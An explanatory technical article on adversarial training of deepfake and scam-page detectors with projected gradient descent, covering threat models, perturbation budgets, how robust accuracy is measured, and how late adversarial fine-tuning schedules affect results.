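# Adversarial training of image and text detectors with projected gradient descent: what accuracy gains on perturbed test sets show

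## Detectors, small perturbations and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers slightly alter some of the training inputs, choosing alterations that the current model tends to get wrong, and then train the model to classify the altered inputs correctly. Researchers developed the method on general image classifiers, and others have since applied it to detectors, which are classifiers that flag an input as belonging to an unwanted class such as fake, fraudulent or unsafe. Developers usually compute the alterations with projected gradient descent (PGD), and they usually cite higher accuracy on a test set of altered inputs as evidence that the training worked. The strength of that evidence depends on which model the testers computed the alterations against and how hard they searched for alterations that cause errors.

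### Detectors and their opponents

A detector turns an input into a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most current image detectors are neural networks, which compute the score from the pixel values using layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear functions between them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

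Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, studied five deepfake detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine and manipulated faces. The detectors rely on different traces of forgery. For example, Xception, a general-purpose image network, works from the pixels, while SPSL searches an image's frequency spectrum for the distortions that blending and enlarging leave behind.

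Detectors also target scam pages. In *PP3D*, King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) built a detector for web pages that persuade visitors to take a harmful action, such as ringing a fake support line or installing bogus software. Their browser extension takes a screenshot, extracts the visible text with character-recognition software, and passes both to a small neural network. A similar commercial detector is already in wide use. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) describes a vision model that runs on the user's own computer to detect full-screen scams.

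The makers of such systems have good reason to expect attacks. As King and colleagues point out, the attacker controls the scam page and so can add any noise that might get it past the detector, provided the page still deceives people. Scammers also try again after being caught, as when Microsoft detected a scam that impersonated law enforcement and later found the same scam on a new site. Microsoft reports that the scammers moved the page, but not that they altered it to defeat the model. In its 2026 *GenAI* evaluation of deepfake detectors, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mounts adversarial attacks on synthetic images while keeping them realistic to human viewers. NIST also puts the loss of performance between academic tests and deployment at 45–50%, though that figure does not isolate the share that attackers cause.

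### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. In most research, it is an ordinary input with a small change, called a perturbation. Before judging whether a detector resists such inputs, researchers must specify which attackers they are considering. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification a threat model and base it on assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by the same three criteria, as well as by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens.

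With detectors, often only one kind of error matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Scam pages fit that pattern, since nobody gains much from having an honest page blocked. Deepfakes fit it less well, because someone trying to discredit a genuine video would want a detector to flag it.

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can realistically know about the target model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A transfer attack needs neither, because the attacker computes perturbations on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes that they also fool the target. Serrano and colleagues consider white-box attacks largely unrealistic, because operators rarely expose the internals of their models. Carlini and colleagues instead follow a long-established rule from cryptography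 that a defense should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. The first view may suit a deepfake detector that sits on a company's servers, but not one that runs inside the browser, because everyone who installs it, including scammers, receives a copy of the weights. King and colleagues also planned to publish their trained models. White-box testing is useful whichever view is right, because a model that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the converse is not true.

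Capabilities are usually a matter of size. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and a norm supplies the measure of size. If δ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, the two common norms are

ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately and lets the attacker change all of them at once. An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the change, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Image files normally store each color channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and developers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each channel of a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

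In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budget at 8/255 for the small CIFAR-10 pictures and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet ones. Their ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Researchers choose such values so that no permitted change alters the correct label. For deepfakes, Serrano and colleagues chose 9/255 after looking at perturbed images. King and colleagues tried values from 2/255, where the noise on a screenshot is barely visible, to 32/255, where it is obvious.

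Results under different norms or budgets are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all of them by that amount, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half the full range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

### Projected gradient descent

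The loss depends on the input as well as on the weights, so anyone who has the model can compute how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. Together, these rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Developers train a model by using the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, whereas a PGD attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The method is still called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. For a fake image, a higher loss means the model assigns a lower probability to the class "fake".

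Write x for the original input, y for its correct class and L for the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attack starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats one update:

x⁰ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and the sign function reduces it to +1 for each pixel value where an increase would raise the loss and −1 where a decrease would. The step size α sets how far each value moves in one round. The projection Π then returns any value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. Finally, the clip keeps every value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Desale, Mishra and Sinha, 2026) gives a typical recent setting for training, with a random start, ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20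 steps. Its algorithm listing and tests use ε = 2/255, which shows why a reader should check the budget behind each number as well as the one in the method description.

The update uses the sign of the gradient because the perturbation is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. Under this bound, each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the best small step moves every value by the full α in the direction that increases the loss, even where the gradient is tiny. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state the update for any norm in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient, scaled to length α, and the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

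A single pixel value illustrates the projection. Suppose α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, the perturbation starts at zero, and the gradient keeps the same sign. A value of 100 then rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. A value of 252 rises only to 255, because it is clipped to the valid pixel range before it reaches the ε limit. If changes elsewhere in the image flip the gradient's sign, the pixel value reverses direction and moves toward its other limit.

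With a random start, a value can begin at the wrong limit and have 16 levels to cross, which takes eight steps of 2. Serrano and colleagues' attack takes four steps of 4/255 with a budget of 9/255, so such a value can move at most 16 of the 18 levels it needs to reach the far limit. This hardly mattered against ordinary detectors, where the attack still succeeded on 99.6% of inputs, but a short search is a more serious weakness against a model that has been through adversarial training.

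The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step case: start from the original input and spend the whole budget at once.

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and trained a network on the perturbed inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD) for both attacks and training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and their version became the standard.

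FGSM computes the gradient once, at the starting point, whereas PGD recomputes it after every step. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) compared the two on one small network that recognizes handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy. At a budget of 0.02, on the scale from 0 to 1, the attacks were almost equally effective and accuracy stayed above 97%. At 0.15, accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under 20-step PGD. Repeating PGD from five different random starts changed its result by less than 0.2 points, so the choice of starting point does not explain the gap. Serrano and colleagues found a similar difference on the deepfake detectors, where FGSM succeeded on 71.7% of inputs and PGD on 99.6%.

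### Why tiny changes add up

A model simple enough to work through by hand shows how a change of a few brightness levels can overturn a confident verdict. Suppose that a deepfake detector multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability that the image is fake:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of m = 0.001, so no single pixel matters much. If the detector assigns a 95% probability that an image is fake, the image's score is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94.

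To lower the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

ε · m · n = (8/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.72

The new score is about −1.78, and the confidence drops from 95% to about 14.5%. Even a change of 5 brightness levels would be enough, since it brings the confidence to just under 50%. In a real image the drop would be slightly smaller, because pixels that are already black or white can change in only one direction.

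Random noise of the same size barely changes the detector's score. If each value independently moves up or down by 8 levels with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel. With weights that all have absolute size 0.001, the score typically shifts by about 0.012, roughly 390 times less than under attack, and the confidence stays within a fraction of a percentage point of 95%. Testing with random noise or ordinary camera grain therefore reveals little about how the detector performs under attack.

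The ε·m·n rule comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who also demonstrated it on a linear classifier. The classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Ignoring clipping, FGSM is the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier within a given budget. PGD reaches the same point after enough steps, because the gradient never changes sign.

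Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. That part of the argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks respond along straight lines from an input and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The linear example therefore explains how thousands of negligible changes can combine into a large one, but it does not predict the numbers for a deep detector. Where the loss surface curves, the first gradient soon becomes inaccurate, so an attack that recomputes it has the advantage.

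### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is much more demanding. An input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change that the budget allows:

robust accuracy = share of test inputs (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f(x) is the class that the model assigns. It can never exceed clean accuracy, since making no change at all is one of the options.

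Serrano and colleagues define attack success rate as the fraction of attacked samples that the model misclassifies after the attack. When testers attack the whole test set, accuracy under attack is 100% minus this rate. Some researchers attack or count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and then the conversion also depends on clean accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 50% on the correctly classified inputs, accuracy under attack is 45% rather than 50%. Serrano and colleagues also report an attack mitigation rate, which is the relative drop in attack success rate after adversarial training, so a fall from 80% to 20% would be a mitigation rate of 75%.

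Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is, because unwanted inputs are rare in use. If 10 pages in 10,000 are scams, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Security researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. For a 1% false-positive rate, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless pages, then measures the share of scam pages it flags. King and colleagues tested with 500 harmless pages and 500 scams, so the detector flagged 5 harmless pages at this threshold. Before adversarial training, it caught 100% of the unperturbed scams, but only 56.4% when the scams were perturbed with an image budget of 16/255 and altered text.

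Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine input, so random guessing gives 50%.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because its definition requires the detector to be correct for all δ. For the linear detector above, this can be checked with simple algebra. No allowed perturbation can make the detector miss an image it correctly flags if the image's score exceeds ε·m·n, here 4.72, which corresponds to a confidence of about 99.1%. For neural networks, however, Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, and for the usual norms it is NP-hard even with a single layer.

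In practice, testers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed a harmful perturbation. Accuracy under any real attack is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy on the same inputs, and usually higher. Adding a better attack can lower the estimate but not raise it, as long as the tester counts an input as lost once any attack has fooled the model on it. RobustBench's standard test does this by running four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that survived the earlier ones.

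Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's classification of a given input, and the bound is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their ranking because they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, particularly for models not trained with certification in mind.

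One of Mądry and colleagues' experiments shows how far apart different upper bounds can lie. They trained a single network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and then measured its accuracy in several ways:

| How they made the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD on a copy trained only on natural images | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
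| FGSM on the network itself | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD on the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD on the network itself | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network and the same budget. The network's robust accuracy on these test images is at most 45.8%, and the higher figures below the first row overestimate it because they come from weaker attacks. Someone who ran only the attack in the second row could have reported that adversarial perturbations barely reduce the network's accuracy.

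### Stored, fresh and adaptive attacks

That second row resembles a common way of testing detectors, which uses a stored perturbed test set. A developer perturbs a test set once, using the original detector, then retrains the detector and scores the new version on the same files. This takes little computation and gives every model identical inputs. Serrano and colleagues made their set by running three attacks on each of the five original deepfake detectors, and they scored all the retrained versions on the resulting images. They chose this method to study attackers who have no access to the defended model. A stored set is a fair test for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how the retrained detector performs when someone attacks it directly.

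In a fresh attack, the tester computes new perturbations against the model being evaluated. With seven PGD steps in both cases, Mądry and colleagues' network was 86.0% accurate on perturbations computed against a different network and 50.0% accurate under a fresh attack.

An attack computed on a network's current weights can be weaker than one computed on an earlier version of the network. After training a network on FGSM perturbations, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 17.9% under a new FGSM attack and 19.6% under perturbations computed on the original network. An attacker with full access to the retrained network could also have used the older perturbations, so the new attack did not find the worst perturbations the budget allowed.

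An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works, and the attacker keeps adjusting it until it succeeds or they give up. Running PGD on the finished detector with a software library's default settings is a new attack, but not an adaptive one. The distinction matters most under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack, so PGD fails even though inputs that would fool the model exist. An adaptive attacker who suspects masking can change the loss, or stop using gradients and instead query the model repeatedly and use its outputs. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such an attacker to be "of very limited utility". Tramèr and colleagues, who broke all thirteen published defenses they examined, add that nobody can automate this work because each defense needs its own attack.

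## Adding PGD perturbations late in a detector's training

Developers can train a detector on PGD perturbations from the first epoch, or pass through the training images. Many instead start with a detector or image encoder that already works and add the perturbations only in the last few epochs or in a short stage afterward. This late adversarial fine-tuning has the same objective as full adversarial training but takes far less computation. The resulting robustness depends heavily on the starting model and on how abruptly developers introduce the perturbations.

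### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation for each image:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the labeled training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD, so the loss they minimize is somewhat lower than the true worst case.

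Training on perturbed images alone tends to reduce clean accuracy. Many developers therefore use a mixed loss, which adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary one with a weight λ:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and larger values favor robustness. In a related loss, TRADES, the second term instead penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed images, whether or not those predictions are right. *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists results for two weights of this term on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Increasing the weight from 1 to 6 raised accuracy under PGD from 44.3% to 53.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 81.2%.

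For a deepfake detector, one round of training runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labeled images, both genuine and fake.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, starting from a random point inside the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and, with a mixed loss, on the originals too.
4. Update the weights once to lower that loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

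PGD pushes the "fake" score down on fake images and up on genuine ones. If a developer perturbs only the fake images in order to reduce missed fakes, the detector could learn to treat the noise itself as a sign of forgery.

Step 2 has to compute new perturbations each time because the inner maximum depends on the weights θ, and once θ has changed, the old perturbations are no longer the worst ones. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network was far more accurate against perturbations computed on another network than against new ones computed on its own weights.

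Adding a fixed batch of perturbed images to the training data is much weaker than recomputing perturbations during training. The detector soon learns to classify the fixed images, their loss approaches zero, and they stop contributing to training, although other harmful perturbations remain within the budget. New perturbations can build on earlier ones. In *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) store a starting perturbation for every training image and strengthen it each time the image comes up again.

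### Why developers start late

Cost is the most obvious reason. Count one unit as a forward and a backward pass through the network for every training image, which is what an ordinary epoch takes. Each PGD step needs another such pass to obtain the gradient with respect to the pixels, so an epoch with 10-step PGD costs about 10 + 1 = 11 units. A 30-epoch training run then costs

- 30 × 11 = 330 units if every epoch is adversarial
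- 25 × 1 + 5 × 11 = 80 units if only the last 5 are.

Starting late reduces computation by about three quarters. A mixed loss adds one pass over the original images per adversarial epoch, which brings the second total to 85.

Measured times roughly agree with this count. Li and colleagues needed 133 seconds per epoch for 10-step PGD training and 20 seconds for a single-step method. The ratio is 6.7, compared with 5.5 from the count.

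Developers also start late because most of them build on pretrained encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a small classifier can use. CLIP, for example, is a widely used encoder trained on image–caption pairs. Almost all public encoders were trained without PGD, and few teams have the computing budget to retrain them with it.

Strong perturbations at the start of fine-tuning can waste what a pretrained encoder has learned. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) adapted ordinary encoders to new classification tasks over 50 epochs. Without perturbations, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With a constant perturbation budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on everyday objects, epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft variants. Longer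 delays were associated with lower final accuracy on clean images. These tasks have at least 100 classes, whereas a two-class detector starts at 50% accuracy by chance, so its developer would need a higher threshold to see the same delay.

### The early case for a short adversarial stage

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, argued that a short adversarial stage could match or beat full adversarial training. On the two CIFAR data sets, they trained a network normally for 200 epochs and then fine-tuned it on PGD perturbations for 10. For ImageNet, they started from a publicly available network. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started low so that the network would keep its accuracy on ordinary images while it learned perturbed ones. It rose over the first few epochs and then fell quickly to leave little time for overfitting.

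| Data set and test budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 min |
| | Full PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 min |
| | 10-epoch fine-tuning | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Ordinary | 82% | 0.0% | about 750 min |
| | Full PGD | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 min |
| | 10-epoch fine-tuning | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 min |
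| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.1% | not given |
| | Full PGD | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
| | 10-epoch fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

The CIFAR-100 comparison is the cleanest because all three rows use the same network. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network has a different depth from the other two. The 486 minutes evidently exclude ordinary training, which alone takes longer. Including it brings the CIFAR-100 total to about 1,240 minutes, still a quarter of the time for full PGD training. On ImageNet, fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy under attack than full training.

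A better starting model helped a great deal. When Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network pretrained on about a billion images, clean accuracy rose to 74.5% and accuracy under PGD to 50.5%.

All the accuracies under attack were measured with 20-step PGD. Jeddi and colleagues considered that sufficient because they believed a model that resists PGD also resists every other gradient-based attack. But a failed PGD search gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and later experiments with stronger attacks had mixed results. When Ngnawé and colleagues retested some of their fine-tuned models with AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses, accuracy fell by only about one point. In other fine-tuned models, discussed below, the score under a stronger attack was a third of the score under a simpler one. Neither result shows how far the 51.7% would fall.

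*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) also qualifies the claim that a short stage is enough. It compared 1,440 combinations of encoder, loss, training protocol and data set, scoring each model on clean images, on everyday corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three norms. The best model after 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning averaged about 66% accuracy over all these tests. The best after 5 epochs averaged about 41%, and the top three 5-epoch models all started from encoders that had already been adversarially trained.

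In those 5 epochs, the model had to learn a new task as well as robustness, whereas Jeddi and colleagues' networks had already been trained on their tasks. The result is therefore most relevant to teams that turn a general-purpose encoder into a deepfake detector in a few adversarial epochs, and less so to teams that harden a finished detector.

Very short stages work when the starting model is already robust. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) extended the robustness of models from perturbations in one norm to perturbations in several. One epoch was enough on ImageNet, and three were enough on CIFAR-10.

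### Raising the budget gradually

A developer who starts late still has to decide whether to switch to the full budget at once. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this with a schedule that trains without perturbations until epoch T₁, raises the budget in a straight line until epoch T₂ and then holds it at the target ε:

ε(t) = 0 for t < T₁

ε(t) = ε · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

ε(t) = ε for t ≥ T₂

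They ran many versions on a data set of 196 car models, with an ordinary pretrained encoder and a target of 4/255. The attack in the last column is APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Budget over 50 epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full from the start | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Switched on at epoch 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| Switched on at epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
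| Switched on at epoch 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Raised from epoch 12 to 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| Raised from epoch 12 to 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Raised from epoch 25 to 37 | 84.0% | 39.5% |
| Raised from epoch 25 to 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

When Ngnawé and colleagues switched to PGD at epoch 12 or 25, the model had already learned the task, but its performance collapsed and never recovered. A developer who trains a detector normally and then turns on PGD at full strength does something worryingly similar. Jeddi and colleagues also switched abruptly, but their model didn't collapse. The learning rate is a likely reason, since theirs started low, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which keeps the rate high a quarter or even half of the way through training. Neither group varied the switch and the learning rate together, so this explanation is a guess.

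The last row shows the opposite problem, where the budget reaches its target only at the end of training. Clean accuracy stays high, but the model gets almost no training on full-strength perturbations, so its accuracy under attack is lower.

Across six encoders and five data sets, the schedule from epoch 12 to 37 always gave higher clean accuracy than a constant perturbation budget. At a target of 8/255, it also gave higher accuracy under attack in 28 of 30 cases. At 4/255, the constant budget gave higher accuracy under attack in 9 of 30 cases.

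Developers can also train with a larger perturbation budget than they use in testing. On CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 and kept the test budget at 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 23.3% to 25.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.6%.

### Layers, clean images and PGD steps

A detector built on a pretrained encoder also has a small classifier, or head, that turns the encoder's embedding into a score. Training only the head takes little compute. But if a perturbation moves a fake image's embedding into the region where genuine images lie, no head can separate the two. Hou and colleagues argue that every layer has to change, because a perturbation grows as it passes from one layer to the next.

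Heuillet and colleagues' results support them. The best model with a frozen encoder and a trained head averaged about 43% on their tests, compared with 66% when the whole network was trainable.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a worse failure in LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They trained it on PGD perturbations but updated only the parts after its ordinary CLIP encoder. Its captioning score on clean images, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 100.3 to 54.8. The score was zero under their strongest attack.

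The opposite advice applies when the encoder is already robust. With an encoder that had undergone large-scale adversarial pretraining, the same procedure raised the captioning score under the strongest attack from 41.6 to 43.5. When Malik and colleagues also trained the encoder, the score dropped to 35.1.

Desale and colleagues train only part of an ordinary CLIP encoder. They first train only the head for two epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001. They then also train the encoder's last projection layer, at a rate 100 times lower, and keep the earlier layers frozen. They report better accuracy under 20-step PGD than earlier methods on three benchmarks, though the perturbations were no larger than 2/255.

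Task difficulty may matter too. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* compares seven ways of fine-tuning and finds that small updates to peripheral parameters, such as changing only the bias terms, balance accuracy and robustness best on simple tasks, while changes to the attention layers do better on harder ones.

Hou and colleagues use one clean image for every perturbed image, so that training continues to reinforce what the model learned before. Desale and colleagues use the same ratio and average the losses on clean and perturbed images.

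The number of PGD steps seems to matter less, as long as there is more than one. Malik and colleagues trained their robust model with one, three and five steps. The captioning scores under the strongest attack were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7, and accuracy on questions about images was 27.3%, 30.2% and 29.8%. Since each step adds a full unit of compute per epoch, three steps were a sensible choice for training there, though a test needs many more.

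### Two ways that training fails

Single-step training with FGSM takes only about 2 units per epoch, but it can break down within one epoch, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. When Li and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.4% after epoch 20 to 0% after epoch 21.

It happens because training can lower the loss either by making the model robust or by making the attack weak. FGSM takes a single step to the edge of the budget, so the model only has to do well at that one point. The loss can be low there but still high halfway along the step, where PGD evaluates it and FGSM doesn't.

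Li and colleagues confirmed that the attack had become weak by testing the FGSM perturbations on a separate, robust network. From epoch 21 on, the perturbations did barely more damage than random noise.

The problem appears in the training curves only if someone runs a second attack. Accuracy on single-step perturbations keeps rising or jumps, while accuracy under multi-step PGD collapses. A developer who trains with FGSM should therefore run PGD on some validation images after every epoch.

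Using several PGD steps during training makes the collapse much less likely, and a random starting point can too. In Li and colleagues' comparison, single-step training with a random start reached 46.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, close to the 47.4% for 10-step PGD training.

Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks early on the test images and then declines. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 10-step PGD, test accuracy under attack fell from 47.4% at epoch 30 to 31.7% at epoch 200, while the training loss continued to drop. Clean test accuracy is a poor warning sign because it falls less than accuracy under attack, as Jeddi and colleagues found.

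The two groups explain the decline differently. Jeddi and colleagues attribute it to ordinary overfitting, because the network has to learn a whole region around each training image from too few images. They fine-tuned one pretrained network with six schedules that each halved the learning rate at regular intervals. The longer the intervals, the better the network did on perturbed training images and the worse it did on test images.

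Li and colleagues think the training perturbations gradually become too weak, as they do with FGSM. As evidence, they show that the gap between 5-step and 20-step PGD widens during training, and that a method that keeps strengthening the perturbations largely avoids the decline.

Their account fits the sudden FGSM collapse very well. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the slower decline, because a weakening attack should raise measured accuracy on both training and test images, but the two curves diverge.

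A late start reduces the risk of robust overfitting because the adversarial stage is short. Ngnawé and colleagues found this overfitting negligible over 50 epochs and reported results for their final models. In longer runs, the usual remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD on validation images after each epoch and keep the best version. Those images must be separate from the test set, since choosing the version that does best on the test set would inflate the result.

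### Keeping the embedding in place

A different approach hardens the encoder without using any labels. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains a second copy, φ, so that it gives a perturbed image z the embedding that the original gave the clean image x:

L(φ, x) = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

PGD searches for the z whose embedding lies farthest from the target, and the weight update pulls it back. If the detector's head is linear, with weights w, the benefit is easy to state. The difference between the score of the perturbed image and the original score of the clean one is at most

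‖w‖₂ · ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂

so a small distance between embeddings guarantees a small change in the score. An existing head can stay in use, and one hardened encoder can serve several detectors. The guarantee holds only for the true maximum distance, however, and PGD may miss it.

Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, used this method, which they took from Schlarmann and colleagues. Their system searches a registry of generated images for an image's perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone crops or compresses the image. If it finds no match, it uses a detector with a CLIP-type encoder.

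The hashing model shows why the frozen copy is necessary. Singhi and colleagues first trained it to give an image and its perturbed version the same hash, with no reference to the original model. It learned to give every image the same hash, which satisfies that objective perfectly but makes the hashes useless. They prevented this by using the original model's hashes as fixed targets.

Hardening the detector took 20,000 iterations of 128 ImageNet images each, or about two passes through the data. It used 10-step PGD with ε = 4 (brightness levels out of 255) and a learning rate of 0.00001. The test then attacked both the ordinary and the hardened detector with 100 steps of APGD, using 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of four generators. Each row below compares one generator's images with the real ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

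| Generator | Clean: ordinary | Clean: hardened | ε = 4: ordinary | ε = 4: hardened | ε = 8: ordinary | ε = 8: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 55.9% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 83.8% | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | 97.2% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 86.7% | 68.5% | 86.4% |
| Firefly | 62.3% | 57.4% | 63.2% | 82.6% | 64.1% | 82.5% |
| Midjourney v5 | 68.9% | 61.4% | 65.1% | 85.0% | 66.2% | 83.8% |
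| Average | 71.1% | 64.4% | 64.7% | 84.5% | 66.3% | 83.7% |

The apparent gain of about 20 points in accuracy under attack from hardening is questionable. The hardened detector averages 84.5% under attack but only 64.4% on clean images, and accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy when both are measured the same way on the same images. The ordinary detector also does slightly better at ε = 8 than at ε = 4, although the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows.

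Either the attack did not raise the loss as intended, or the clean and attacked columns differ in some other way, such as how the images were cropped and compressed. Singhi and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the 20-point gain can't be used as evidence of robustness.

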